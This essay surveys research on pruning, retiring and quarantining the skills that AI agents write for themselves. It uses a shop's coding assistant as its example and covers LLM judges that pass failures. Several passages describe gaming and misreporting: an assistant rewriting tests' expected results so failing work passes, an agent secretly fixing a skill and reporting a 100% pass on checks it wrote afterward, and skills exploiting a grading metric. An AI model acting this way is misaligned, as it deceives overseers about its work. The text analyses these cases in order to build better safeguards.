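The four signals based on use and results would all keep the shortcut that falsifies tests and delete the item that protects customer data. *BrainMem* would exempt the shortcut from pruning, because it exempts any guideline with at least five successes and a success rate of 80% or more. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the shortcut has the highest success rate of the three items, so any cut-off strict enough to remove it would also remove the other two.

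This happens because usefulness and safety can conflict. The shortcut scores well because it skips fixing the program, and the confirmation rule scores badly because it is meant to stop some tasks from finishing.

Some protective items do look useful, however. In the experiments by Tam and colleagues, about three quarters of the lessons that gpt-6-sol selected were defensive, meaning that they mainly preserved correctness or avoided known failures. But the agent had a reason to avoid those failures, because they would have lowered its score. The shop's assistant, by contrast, gets no credit in the log for asking a developer.

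### Usefulness and permission

Chen and colleagues apply their distinction between usefulness and permission to what they call promotions, in which something learned in one episode gains a more lasting, general or active role. A promotion is safe only if the agent has authority for the new role and the item's original restrictions still hold in the new setting. The system must also keep any evidence against the item and be able to trace it to its source. Success at a task meets none of these conditions by itself.

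Tam and colleagues tested a rule based on usefulness alone. If a lesson had contributed to at least one improvement, it became a standing instruction included in every later prompt. Results rose by 3.0% on average, but some lessons stayed in force after the solution had changed and their original conditions no longer applied.

Because of this distinction, the shop could also keep the skill and require a developer's approval for each use, instead of deleting it. Changing a test's expected result is legitimate when a developer has deliberately changed what the program should do. The 57 successes show that the shortcut makes tests pass, but nobody gave the assistant permission to use it whenever a test fails. Chen and colleagues likewise treat permission to store an item as separate from permission to act on it.

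### Counting harm as an outcome

A defender of outcome measures could reply that the shop has defined success badly. If a task counted as successful only when the assistant left the tests alone, the shortcut's success rate would fall to almost zero and even the simplest pruning rule would delete it. Minton's formula can also include harm. If the confirmation rule prevents a £50,000 loss once in every 2,000 tasks, it is worth £25 per task, far more than the cost of having the assistant read it.

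The reply works for the shortcut, because the assistant used it in 60 of 200 tasks and a reviewer who checked a handful of them would notice the altered tests. It works less well for the confirmation rule, because someone has to know how often accidents would happen without it. Suppose one task in 200 involves deleting customer records, and the assistant would delete the wrong ones in a tenth of those tasks if it didn't have the rule. If the team removed the rule and watched the next 200 tasks, it would have about a 10% chance of seeing an accident. It would need to watch about 6,000 tasks to have a 95% chance, which would take two and a half years at 200 tasks a month. While the rule stays in place, the only evidence of its value is an occasional refusal, which the log records as a failure.

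Staged tests avoid this problem by making the rare situation common. If the team used a copy of the database and gave the assistant only requests to delete records, 29 runs without the rule would give the team a 95% chance of seeing a wrong deletion. But somebody has to think of the situation first. For unforeseen dangers, the team can at least exempt protective items from automatic deletion for disuse or low success rates. Tian and colleagues exempt their system's initial skills from removal for poor results. The shop could exempt every rule that restricts what the assistant may do, though outdated restrictions would then accumulate until someone reviewed them.

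## Deciding when the evidence is enough to retire a skill

Suppose one of the shop's skills has failed in three of its first five tasks. It may be a bad skill, but a skill that succeeds 70% of the time would also fail at least three of its first five tasks about one time in six. Retiring it now may lose a useful skill, while waiting may let a bad one fail at more tasks. The team has to decide how many trials to wait for and know whether the log records successes and failures correctly.

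### A rule that waits for 100 trials

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, proposed a rule for agents that write their own skills. They were worried about libraries that grow until the agent performs worse than it would with no skills at all. For each skill, their system looks at the tasks in which the agent used it and computes a score that they call the skill's contribution:

$$\hat c = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}}$$

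The system retires a skill once it has at least 100 trials and a contribution of −0.10 or lower, which means a success rate of 45% or lower. It also keeps at most 50 active skills and evicts the one with the lowest contribution when a new skill would exceed that cap.

The researchers tested this on 100 short programming tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 had failed at least once in five attempts. In each of 100 rounds, the agent attempted every task with one skill or none. The system then wrote new skills wherever three or more failures on the 60 training tasks shared a pattern. Over three runs with different random seeds, the average pass rate on the other 40 tasks, which were used only to measure progress, rose from about 26% to 58%. The gain between the first ten rounds and the last ten was 32.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 when the system kept writing skills but never showed them to the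 agent.

A harsher variant retired any skill whose contribution was zero or lower after only 20 trials. This shrank the library to two active skills, and the pass rate ended 0.019 below its starting level. The three runs changed by −0.005, −0.027 and −0.025, so that small drop could be chance, but the loss of the whole 0.328 gain is much too large to be.

Zhang and colleagues blame the small number of trials, which means a useful skill can be removed after an unlucky streak. But the variant also raised the required success rate from just over 45% to just over 50%, and on tasks this hard that may matter as much. A skill that raises the pass rate from 26% to 45% is very useful, but it has a 75% chance of succeeding in ten or fewer of its first 20 trials. More trials wouldn't prevent its removal, because its true success rate is below the new limit.

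The experiment also doesn't show how much retirement contributed to the gain, because none of the eight variants switched retirement off. Removing a page of guidance on how to write skills cut the gain to 0.187. Forcing the agent to use the top search result, even when no skill suited the task, cut it to 0.077. Doubling the cap to 100 skills hardly changed the average, but the three runs ranged from 0.172 to 0.440.

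The system removed an average of 89 skills per run, probably many of them because of the cap and not because they failed the 100-trial test. Testing all 89 would take 8,900 trials. The agent made 10,000 attempts, and if it used a skill in 73% of them, as it did on the held-out tasks, it produced only about 7,300 trials. In the variant that never showed the agent a skill, the system still counted 15 skills as retired, although none had been through a trial.

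### What the rule guarantees

The paper includes a mathematical guarantee that the expected pass rate cannot fall below the agent's rate without skills by more than

$$\tau + \varepsilon + C\delta$$

The retirement threshold is $\tau = 0.10$ and the cap is $C = 50$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how far a skill's measured contribution may be from its true value, and $\delta$ is the chance that the error is larger than $\varepsilon$. The researchers set $\varepsilon = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.001$, which gives a maximum fall of 0.35.

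They took these values from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ independent trials is likely to stray from its true value:

$$\delta \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

The term $b-a$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible results of one trial. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the paper, uses a difference of 1 in its calculation. That would be right if a failure counted as 0 and a success as 1, but the contribution formula counts a failure as −1, so the difference is 2. With 100 trials and a tolerance of 0.20, the chance of error is then $2e^{-2}$, or about 27% per skill. Over 50 skills, $C\delta$ comes to about 13.5, which makes the guarantee meaningless because a pass rate cannot fall by more than 1.

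Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound, and the rule errs less often than that in practice. For a skill near the threshold, the usual normal approximation puts the chance of misjudging it by 0.20 or more at about 5%. At that rate, the rule would still misjudge two or three of 50 skills by that much.

A tolerance of 0.10 with an error chance of 0.001 requires

$$n = \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.6}{0.01} \approx 1{,}520$$

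trials per skill, or 76,000 for a full library. The shop's deployment skill, at 20 deployments a week, would reach 100 trials in five weeks but 1,520 only after about a year and a half. The maximum fall would then be 0.25. For an agent that starts at 90% this is a real limit, but on the paper's own tasks, where the agent starts at 26%, it would permit almost total failure. The published figure of 0.35 was already larger than that starting rate.

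The proof and the rule also define contribution differently, which more trials would not fix. In the proof, contribution is the pass rate with the skill minus the pass rate without it. The rule's formula leaves out the pass rate without the skill. For a skill that cuts the pass rate from 90% to 50%, the true loss is 0.40, but the formula gives zero, so the rule keeps the skill forever. For a skill that raises the pass rate from 26% to 40%, the formula gives −0.20, so the rule retires it.

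The proof also assumes that every active skill has already completed 100 trials. In a full library, 50 skills share about 73 uses per round, so an average skill needs almost 70 rounds to reach 100 trials, and until then only the cap can remove it.

*EvoMoSkill* avoids some of these problems by comparing a skill's current success rate with its rate at admission, using the same tasks and number of runs. Task difficulty then cancels out. The comparison detects only deterioration, though, so the admission tests must catch skills that were harmful from the start.

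### When the judge passes failures

In the programming experiment, automated tests decided whether an answer was correct, but many tasks have no such tests. If the shop's assistant writes a weekly sales report, the team may use a language model as the judge. A false pass occurs when the judge scores a failure as a success.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Curator*, studied what false passes do to the retirement rule. If a skill truly succeeds in a share $p$ of its tasks, and the judge passes a share $f$ of the failures, the log will show a success rate of

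$$p + (1-p)f$$

The rule retires a skill only if its recorded success rate is 45% or lower. If a skill succeeds 20% of the time and the judge passes a fraction $f$ of its failures, the recorded rate is $0.2 + 0.8f$, which exceeds 0.45 once $f$ is above 0.3125. So the rule keeps this skill if the judge passes a third of its failures. More trials would only estimate the inflated rate more precisely.

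Symmetric noise does much less damage. If the judge mislabels a share $e$ of successes and the same share of failures, the measured contribution becomes $(1-2e)(2p-1)$. This is closer to zero than the true contribution but has the same sign as long as $e$ is below one half. The table shows how many errors of each kind would keep the rule from retiring a bad skill.

| True success rate of the skill | Escapes if the judge passes more than this share of failures | Escapes if the judge reverses more than this share of all verdicts |
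|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 45% |
| 20% | 31% | 42% |
| 30% | 21% | 38% |
| 40% | 8% | 25% |

To test this, the researchers added errors of each kind to the results of a scoring program that makes no random errors. They used a report-writing task and checked the findings on programming. Retirement still worked with symmetric noise, but false passes disabled it beyond a sharp threshold. The same pattern held across domains and failure rates, and only judges with almost no false passes avoided this problem.

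The team might not notice that false passes have stopped skills from being retired for poor results, because the library's size cap still evicts skills and, in many of the experiments, the quality of the agent's work held steady. Quality fell only where false passes also held back the writing of new skills, which the system bases on observed failures. A team should therefore count skills retired for poor results separately from those evicted for space. If retirements for poor results drop to zero, either the skills have become very good or the judge has stopped detecting failures.

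Judges can pass failures even when they examine the right evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which a judge gave a program four out of five and a human gave it two. The judge had noticed the code that discarded error information, but praised it as defensive programming. The agent can also cause false passes. In a test described in *AEVAL* (2026), a skill failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent quietly repaired the skill, ran it again and reported a 100% pass on checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. A test of a skill should therefore count only the first attempt, with the skill's files unchanged.

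### Planting known defects

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting defects to measure the judge's false passes before relying on it. The team takes runs it knows are correct, inserts one defect into a copy of each, and asks the judge to score the copies. The share of defective copies that pass estimates $f$. With 30 planted defects, the judge can pass at most four if the 95% confidence interval is to stay below the 31% limit. To show that the judge would catch a skill that succeeds 40% of the time, the team would need 43 defects and no false passes.

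The team also has to score the original runs, because a judge can catch defects by failing almost everything. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested several judges on 300 faulty and 100 clean runs of a simulated customer support agent. One small model flagged 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs. With that judge, the retirement rule would remove every skill in the library.

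Another model in this study read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It missed 55% of the faults that left the outcome intact, such as a correct refund issued without the required eligibility check. It flagged the other 45%, but this was only about five percentage points above its rate for the clean runs they came from, so most of these detections were chance. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught every skipped check and flagged none of the clean runs. The shop's skipped migration check is a fault of this kind, so a judge that reads only "deployment complete" could not reliably detect it.

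The step-by-step judge had its own weakness, which its overall detection rate of 86% doesn't show. Mohammadi planted four different invented promises in the agent's replies, and the judge flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 cases. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) found similar differences between types of defect in software design diagrams. A skill that makes the agent promise things it can't deliver would pass this judge almost every time, so the team needs a separate false-pass rate for each type of failure it cares about.

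A judge's general accuracy is a poor substitute for this audit. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges on contest programs. Claude and Gemini were statistically indistinguishable at telling accepted programs from rejected ones, but Claude was better at detecting single defects planted in accepted programs, scoring 0.84 against Gemini's 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The control programs had edits that didn't change how they ran, so a judge couldn't score well just by detecting that a program had been edited.

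Asking a second model to check the first is easier than planting defects, but the second model may miss the same failures. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) shows that an audit cannot reveal a bias its grader shares, and cites a case in which judges from other model families repeated one judge's false passes. A team that plants a defect knows the right answer, but it can only plant defects it has thought of.

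### When a judge can stand in for tests

Some tasks are too hard for the judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, argue that a judge without an answer key has to work out the answer for itself and compare. If it solves a share $c$ of the problems and each has $k$ possible answers, the chance that it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

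provided that its mistakes coincide with the agent's at least as often as chance would produce. This exceeds one half only if $c$ is greater than $1/k$, which means that the judge has to do better than guessing. On research mathematics with five options per question, Claude Sonnet solved 27% of the problems, so the formula allows at most 0.54. The measured value was 0.49, no better than a coin toss. On factual questions with free-text answers, Claude solved 57% and reached 0.74, just under the limit of 0.78. The argument applies only where the judge has no other evidence, since checking a calculation's units or running a program can be much easier than solving the problem.

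Published benchmark scores are a bad guide to $c$. On a set of graduate science questions, Claude's accuracy was 84% on the questions it finished, 63% when unfinished questions counted as wrong, and 55% on similar questions it was less likely to have seen in training.

Under the same model of judging, retirement can go wrong in two opposite ways. A judge that solves only 27% of the problems will pass only 27% of correct answers, so the 45% rule would retire even a perfect skill. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, it will pass those mistakes, and bad skills will survive. This is a reason to use a judge from a different model family, although different families can share errors.

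The researchers also let judges decide which revisions of a skill to accept. The two judges that had done no better than chance when screened had false-accept rates of 33% and 50%. A judge that had beaten chance accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the good ones. The resulting skill scored 0.825, compared with 0.908 when an automatic checker decided and 0.875 when the decisions were random. Each figure comes from two or three runs. The results suggest that screening a judge can prevent harmful decisions, but not that it makes the judge as good as real tests.

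If no tests exist, a team can build a substitute from a few human-checked answers. In *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program assembled a metric from small detectors of specific faults, trained it to agree with ten reference examples, and audited it against examples it had not used. Skill libraries that relied on this metric achieved 88–110% of the improvement obtained with correct answers or the best available scoring guide. Without the safeguards based on the reference examples, the metric became useless. At one point, the skills also began exploiting the metric for reports, which an independent judge detected.

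### No longer needed, or never any help

A reliable success rate still doesn't separate the two cases that Wang and colleagues distinguish in *Beyond Gain*. The team can retire a skill that the model has outgrown, but it should repair a skill that never helped or keep it for another model. The rules discussed so far treat these cases very differently:

| Success rate with and without the skill | *Library Drift* rule | Retire if the gain is within 0.10 of zero | Retire if the model scores at least 0.8 without it |
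|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% (no longer needed) | Keep | Retire | Retire |
| 5% and 5% (never helped) | Retire | Retire | Keep and repair |
| 40% and 26% (helps on hard tasks) | Retire | Keep | Keep |
| 50% and 90% (harmful) | Keep | Keep | Retire |

The last column gives the most sensible answer in every row if the skill helps some other model on the same task, a condition that Wang and colleagues require. They also prove that no rule based only on the difference between the two rates can distinguish the first two rows, however many times the team repeats the test.

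Testing a skill on more tasks helps more than repeating one task. Their preferred rule misclassified 11.4% of skills after one run on each of three tasks, compared with 16.1% after three runs on a single task and 15.2% after nine. This is another reason to doubt the 100-trial floor in *Library Drift*, where the agent saw the same tasks in every round. If a skill suited only three of those tasks, all its trials would have come from them.

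The practical benefit of the better rule is less certain. Wang and colleagues applied both rules to 59 skills from a public benchmark. The gain rule retired 31 skills. For 28 of these, no run had met every requirement of the skill's test task, with or without the skill. The rule based on the model's unaided score retired 18. Neither set of removals measurably lowered the agent's benchmark score, although removing every skill lowered it by 19 percentage points.

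False passes also raise the unaided score, making the model look as if it no longer needs the skill. If the judge passes 31% of failures, a model with a true unaided score of 0.71 will appear to reach 0.8, and the team will retire a skill that the model still needs. The same lenient judge can therefore lead the team to keep a harmful skill under one rule and retire a useful one under the other.

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* tests separately for harmful skills and skills the model has outgrown. Its method retires a task-specific skill as outgrown only if the skill no longer helps and the agent's success rate is high even after allowing for sampling error. That rate must also exceed the agent's usual rate on the same type of task without skills, so that easy tasks don't make every skill look outgrown.

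A verdict on a skill holds only for the model it was tested with. Across the four models that Wang and colleagues tested, 37% of skills received contradictory verdicts, so the shop would have to repeat its tests after changing the assistant's model, which it could do only if it had kept the retired skills. *Ratchet* keeps them by changing a skill's status and preserving its record. But a retired skill collects no new trials, so the log won't show that retiring it was a mistake unless someone schedules a retest.

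Even a well-measured success rate justifies removing only the parts of a skill that the tests exercised. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) argues that success at authorised tasks can justify deleting redundant instructions, but not rules about who may authorise an action if the tests never varied who gave the authorisation. The shop's deployment skill might contain both kinds of text, and a model that deploys perfectly without the skill may still need the line specifying whose approval to get.

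## Removing skills that other skills were built on

If the shop's team retires the deployment skill, the emergency-release skill that calls it will stop working, and someone will notice at the next emergency. Skills that only copied parts of the deployment skill are harder to find. Suppose that in the ninth week the assistant wrote a skill for importing the supplier's price list, using the deployment skill as an example, and copied the option that skips the migration check. The import skill doesn't call or mention the deployment skill, so it will keep skipping the check after the deployment skill is removed.

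Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, argue that this kind of inheritance makes contamination of a skill library irreversible. They conclude that a system must check each skill before the agent first uses it, because deleting bad skills afterwards is too late. Contamination can begin when the agent turns one ordinary noisy episode into a lasting skill, and *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) presents a benchmark for this case.

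### How one skill shapes the next

The agent in the study by Shang and colleagues works in rounds. In round $r$ it attempts a set of tasks with its whole library $M_{r-1}$ in the prompt. It then writes new skills $S_r$ from its records of those attempts:

$$S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1}), \qquad M_r = M_{r-1} \cup G(S_r)$$

Here $\pi$ is the writing process and $G$ is the check that new skills must pass to join the library. An ungated library has no such check. Because the writing process depends on $M_{r-1}$, a flaw in an old skill can reappear in a new one. Shang and colleagues define the descendants of a skill $s$, written $\mathrm{desc}(s)$, as all skills that the agent wrote in later rounds with $s$ in its context.

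They measure harm by how the success rate $R$ on a task $\tau$ changes when a set of skills $A$ joins the library:

$$g(A, \tau) = R(M \cup A, \tau) - R(M, \tau)$$

A single skill contaminates the library if this gain is negative. For example, a skill that clears the log folder before every run would ruin a task that requires reading yesterday's log.

Two skills that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. One might compress log files to save space, while another searches the uncompressed files for errors. With both in the library, the search finds nothing and the agent reports that there are no errors.

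When contamination affects the whole library, the success rate rises until the library reaches some size $k^*$, then falls. For example, a library of 100 skills might outperform both an earlier version with 30 and a later one with 180.

The formal version of the irreversibility argument compares two ways of cleaning up:

$$R(M_r \setminus \{s\}) < R(M_r \setminus (\{s\} \cup \mathrm{desc}(s)))$$

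Shang and colleagues claim that deleting a bad skill alone leaves a worse library than deleting it with all its descendants whenever at least one descendant has inherited the flaw. That doesn't follow, because the other descendants may be useful. If one descendant lowers the success rate by two points and nine others raise it by one point each, deleting all ten lowers it by seven points.

### Five rounds of terminal tasks

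The researchers tested the argument on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark in which an agent types commands into a real operating system and a program checks the result. The agent learned from 50 tasks and attempted each one three times per round. With only three handwritten skills, it succeeded 46% of the time. The table compares a skill library without entry checks to one with the researchers' checks.

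| Round | Success, ungated | Skills, ungated | Success, with entry checks | Skills, with entry checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The ungated library lost 12.3 points between the third and fifth rounds. Deleting the eight source skills that the researchers identified as harmful recovered 1.7 points. Deleting all their descendants as well recovered another 5.0 points, leaving 5.6 points unrecovered.

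One of the bad skills dealt with conflicts in git, the version-control program. The agent wrote it in the third round and derived two more skills from it in the fourth, for merging and rebasing code. Both remained after the original was deleted, and the agent kept failing four of seven git tasks in a separate test set.

### Whether the damage was irreversible

Because the library consists of text, anyone with a copy of the third-round version, which had scored 62%, could have restored it and reversed the whole loss. This would have discarded the 74 skills written since, which had on balance made the agent worse. The experiment tests a narrower claim, that deleting selected skills from the latest version does not work as well as restoring the earlier one.

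Even for that claim, the split into 1.7, 5.0 and 5.6 points is hard to interpret. Because the whole library was in the prompt, every skill from the fourth and fifth rounds descends from every skill from the third under the formal definition. Deleting the git skill's lineage would then mean deleting 74 skills, but the researchers name two in their account of it. The missing 5.6 points could reflect useful skills that the clean-up deleted or bad ones that it left behind, depending on which definition it followed.

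Crowding may also explain part of the decline. Li reports that agents can get worse at selecting skills once a library grows from tens of skills to hundreds, so shrinking the library might help no matter which skills the team deletes. Deleting the same number of skills at random would have separated this effect from inheritance, but the reported comparisons don't include that test.

The sample is also small. The 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide, and the fall from 62% to 50% is a net loss of six tasks in 50. If each task counts as one observation, a difference that large would appear by chance more than one time in five. Deleting the sources recovered 1.7 points, which is two or three of 150 runs.

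Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are wide, so they rely on the shapes of the two curves, which they say chance could not produce with 50 tasks. But five scores in random order would rise to a peak and then fall about 12% of the time. They would rise steadily, as the checked library's scores did, less than 1% of the time. The final gap of 22 points between the libraries would occur by chance about 2% of the time. So there is fairly good evidence that the entry checks helped on these tasks, weaker evidence that the ungated library declined, and too little evidence to divide that decline into three parts.

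The agent had also learned from the tasks in the table. On 200 simpler tasks from another benchmark, the ungated library of 179 skills scored 65.5%, which was better than starting afresh with the three handwritten skills (57.5%) but worse than the checked library (69.0%).

These objections do not refute the mechanism itself. As the git example shows, deleting a skill does not change text that the agent has already copied or adapted from it. An unsafe habit could spread in the same way. How often this would happen is unknown, because Shang and colleagues measured only task success. They would not have counted an unsafe habit as contamination if it raised the success rate.

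### Three checks and a joint selection

In their remedy, every new skill starts in a quarantine tier. The system records it there, but the agent cannot see it, either while working or while writing other skills. To leave quarantine, the skill has to pass three checks:

1. A program confirms that the skill has the required fields, such as a name and a condition for using it.
2. The agent attempts 14 tasks reserved for this purpose, with and without the skill. The skill passes if the success rate doesn't fall. It need not rise, because a skill that adds nothing alone may help in combination.
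3. A language model reads the skill and looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe operations.

A skill that passes moves to a middle tier but stays out of the prompt. The system then chooses the active set by testing skills together. It starts with no skills and repeatedly tries the candidate with the largest estimated gain, keeping it only if the set's measured success on the 14 tasks improves. It stops when no candidate helps. If the system added the log-compressing skill first, the log-searching skill would lower the set's success, so the system would leave it out.

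Switching off one part at a time gave these results after five rounds:

| Version | Success | Active skills |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No review by a language model | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No replay on the reserved tasks | 62% | 45 |

The first two losses amount to one and two tasks, so they could easily be chance. Replay and joint selection seem to matter more, as expected, since both select directly for success.

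The order of importance may be different for safety. By the time the shop's assistant wrote its deployment skill, someone had repaired the migration check. An ordinary deployment would have succeeded with or without the check, so replay would have found nothing wrong. The shortcut that changes a test's expected result would even raise the success rate on any task that the altered test scored. Only the language model's review checks for unsafe operations, and its four-point contribution to task success is weak evidence of how many unsafe skills it stops.

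### What entry checks and later pruning cost

Both the replay and the review call a language model, since the agent in the replay is one. Shang and colleagues count only the review's call when they describe their checks as cheap. If the replay uses three runs on each of the 14 tasks, as the joint selection does, it takes 42 runs per candidate, or roughly 36 million tokens at the reported token use per run. The ungated agent wrote about 35 skills a round, so replaying all of them would take about 1,470 runs, almost ten times as many as the agent needed for the round's own tasks. The review needs only one call, so a team should run it before the replay rather than after.

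With forty-two runs, the checks can also err in both directions. If the runs vary independently, a skill that cuts the true success rate from 50% to 40% would pass about one time in five, and a skill with no effect would fail almost half the time. The checks therefore keep harmful skills out of the library partly by rejecting many harmless ones.

Other work supports checking skills before they enter the library. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) compared several ways to screen new skills. When the system checked only that a skill runs, the library filled up with plausible skills that added little, and the system scored 11.5 points lower than the full version, which also had a stronger model review each skill. Admitting every skill without screening gave far worse results.

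According to *Skill-V*, entry checks are not enough, because a library also has to test old skills against new experience and revise them when they turn out to be wrong. Later pruning does this with evidence from real work, but a skill can influence other skills while that evidence accumulates. The shop's deployment skill needs five weeks to reach 100 trials, and in that time the assistant would write both the emergency-release skill and the import skill.

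Pruning can nevertheless remove bad skills reliably when it has good evidence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R2 Flow*, alternate between training an agent and editing its library. Unit tests and other independent checks score individual uses of a skill, separately from the reward that trains the agent. The system waits if it has too few scores. It prunes a skill only if three conditions hold:

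- Even an optimistic estimate of the skill's reliability is too low in every kind of situation where the agent uses it.
- On average, using the skill does not improve results compared with the alternatives.
- Other skills cover all the situations that it covers.

The system then compares the edited library with the old one and restores the old version if success, reward, cost or speed has worsened unacceptably. Of the 37 edits it kept, 33 improved results on held-out tasks. It also removed 11 of 12 harmful skills the researchers had planted, whereas a version that ranked skills only by how much the agent relied on them kept eight of them. When the checks used labels derived from the training reward, 25 of 44 edits raised that reward but lowered the independently verified score.

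The planted skills test whether the skills responsible for failures can be found, but not whether what other skills inherited from them can be removed. The third condition could also protect a dangerous skill. If the shop has only one deployment skill, the rule would never prune it, however often it failed. Because Zhang and colleagues test every edit before adopting it, their results support combining entry checks with pruning more than they support pruning alone.

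*RewardHarness* (2026) describes another system that pruned its library after growing it. The system adopts a new version of the library only if accuracy improves. The best version appeared after about 60 rounds of changes, when the system replaced an overgrown library with a smaller one.

A team could also separate permission to use a skill from permission to learn from it. The assistant might use a new skill for ordinary work, but the system would hide that skill whenever the assistant writes other skills. This would slow inheritance without delaying the skill's first use. Some inheritance would continue because the assistant writes skills from records of its work, and those records would still include what the new skill had led it to do. Shang and colleagues did not test this arrangement, since their quarantine blocks both using a skill and learning from it.

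### Merging, repairing and restoring

Deletion is only one of the operations that a library needs. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, give each skill a contract that lists its preconditions, its operation, its output, a test of that output and its known ways of failing. A graph links each skill to those that need its output. Their system then applies five kinds of maintenance:

- **Merge:** keep the more useful of two redundant skills.
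- **Repair:** restore missing scripts or reference files from a matching skill.
- **Retire:** remove a skill that is seldom useful, provided that a duplicate exists.
- **Add a validator:** give a skill a test of its output if it has none.
- **Add an adapter:** convert one skill's output into the form that the next skill expects.

The system also passes warnings along the graph. A skill's risk score combines its own risk with the highest risk among the skills it depends on:

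$$R^{(t+1)}(s) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{loc}}(s) + \alpha \max_{s' \to s} R^{(t)}(s')$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a deployment skill with a score of 0.9 would raise the emergency-release skill's score from 0.1 to 0.5, enough to prompt a closer look. The import skill would get no warning because it uses an idea from the deployment skill rather than an output, so the graph has no link between them.

In tests on simulated household tasks, these warnings made almost no difference: the success rate was 79.5% with them and 79.0% without. Song and colleagues explain that the planner did not yet use the validators that the warnings had added. Giving the maintained library to seven other agents raised their success rates by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The value of each operation is unclear. Switching off all maintenance between tasks reduced success to 71.9%, but switching off only the adapters reduced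 it to 13.2%. The second test probably also disabled the adapters that the agent inserts while it works.

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to insert, update and delete skills instead of using fixed rules. The reward gave equal weight to another model's success on later related tasks and to the share of valid commands, and much less weight to skill quality and library compactness. With *SkillOS*, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 61.2% of household tasks, compared with 55.7% with the strongest competing memory system. During training, the small model came to insert fewer skills and update more, while deletions remained a small share of its actions.

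Updating existing skills may help performance, but it complicates removal because an updated skill can keep a harmful line from its earlier version. A team that wants to trace the line needs every version of the skill, not just the current text.

Keeping versions also lets a team restore the whole library. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes Persistent Skills, a system that updates its library only between rounds and runs each round on a frozen snapshot. If results get worse, the team knows exactly which version the agent was using. Li describes another system that reverses a reorganisation of skills if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%, so losing a single success is enough to trigger a reversal. If the agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, such a rule would reverse about 29% of harmless changes by chance, assuming that the results before and after are independent.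 It would also miss any harm that doesn't show up in three ordinary tasks.

A snapshot has to cover more than the skills. Restoring the shop's skill library to the fourth week would remove the deployment skill and everything derived from it. But the note dates from the third week, so the assistant would probably write the same option into a new deployment skill. Restoring every store, including the model, to the second week would avoid this, but the shop would lose ten weeks of useful lessons.

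### Records that make lineage removal possible

Removing only the affected skills would preserve more, but it requires knowing which ones they are. Ordinary version control records who changed a file and when. Li points out that it does not record which task, test or user signal justified admitting a skill, and a team needs this information to decide whether to keep the skill. To find the skills that were built on a removed one, the system must also record which skills, in which versions, the agent had in its context when it wrote each new skill. According to Shang and colleagues, existing libraries don't do this. Ding and colleagues found that 153 of the 435 works in their survey deal with provenance, but mostly as a log for accountability and seldom as a structure that a system could use to find what else to delete.

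Recording the context is most useful when the agent reads only a few skills at a time. If the whole library is in the prompt, the record links every new skill to every old one. The system could ask a model which items contributed, and a study of stored conclusions suggests this can work. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that only about a quarter of recorded descendants were wrong after someone corrected a source. A model's narrower selection of links covered roughly half of the descendants at the greatest depth but 95–100% of the wrong ones. But those were yes-or-no conclusions with known rules, and it is harder to tell what influenced a page of instructions.

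Once a team has a record of which items were built on which, the order of repair matters. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every descendant before repairing any, then rebuilds what it can from unaffected material. An item returns to use only after it passes a test and everything it needs has been rebuilt. This keeps the agent from using or learning from a bad descendant during the repair. However, the method covers only recorded descendants, and many withdrawn items may never return. On a set of tool-use tasks, attempting every feasible repair after a deletion restored only 24.6% of the items that the system had marked for repair.

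At the shop, this would mean withdrawing the note and all three skills at once, and having developers deploy by hand until the replacements passed their tests. Without a lineage record, the team could still find the import skill by searching the library for the option that skips the check. But that search would miss a skill that described the same habit in other words, such as advice to deploy in "fast mode".

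## Withdrawing a tool

After the damaged orders, the shop's team decides that the assistant should no longer change the live customer database. The assistant does this with a tool, `write_db`, which runs database commands given as text. The team could hide the tool in the assistant's settings in under a minute, but that would remove only the part of the tool that the model reads.

### What a tool consists of

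Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an agent's software to find and call other programs. A program that offers tools is a server, and the agent's software is its client. A tool's definition includes a name, a description and the inputs it expects, according to the specification's *Tools* page (2026). The model reads the definition and writes a request, the client sends it to the server, and the server runs the tool. The definition doesn't include the server's code or the password it uses. It can also give little idea of what the tool can do. For example, the specification's `execute_sql` tool has a six-word description but accepts any database query.

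The shop's tool has five parts, and hiding it affects only the first:

| Part | At the shop | After the team hides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the context | The name, purpose and inputs of `write_db` | Gone from new sessions |
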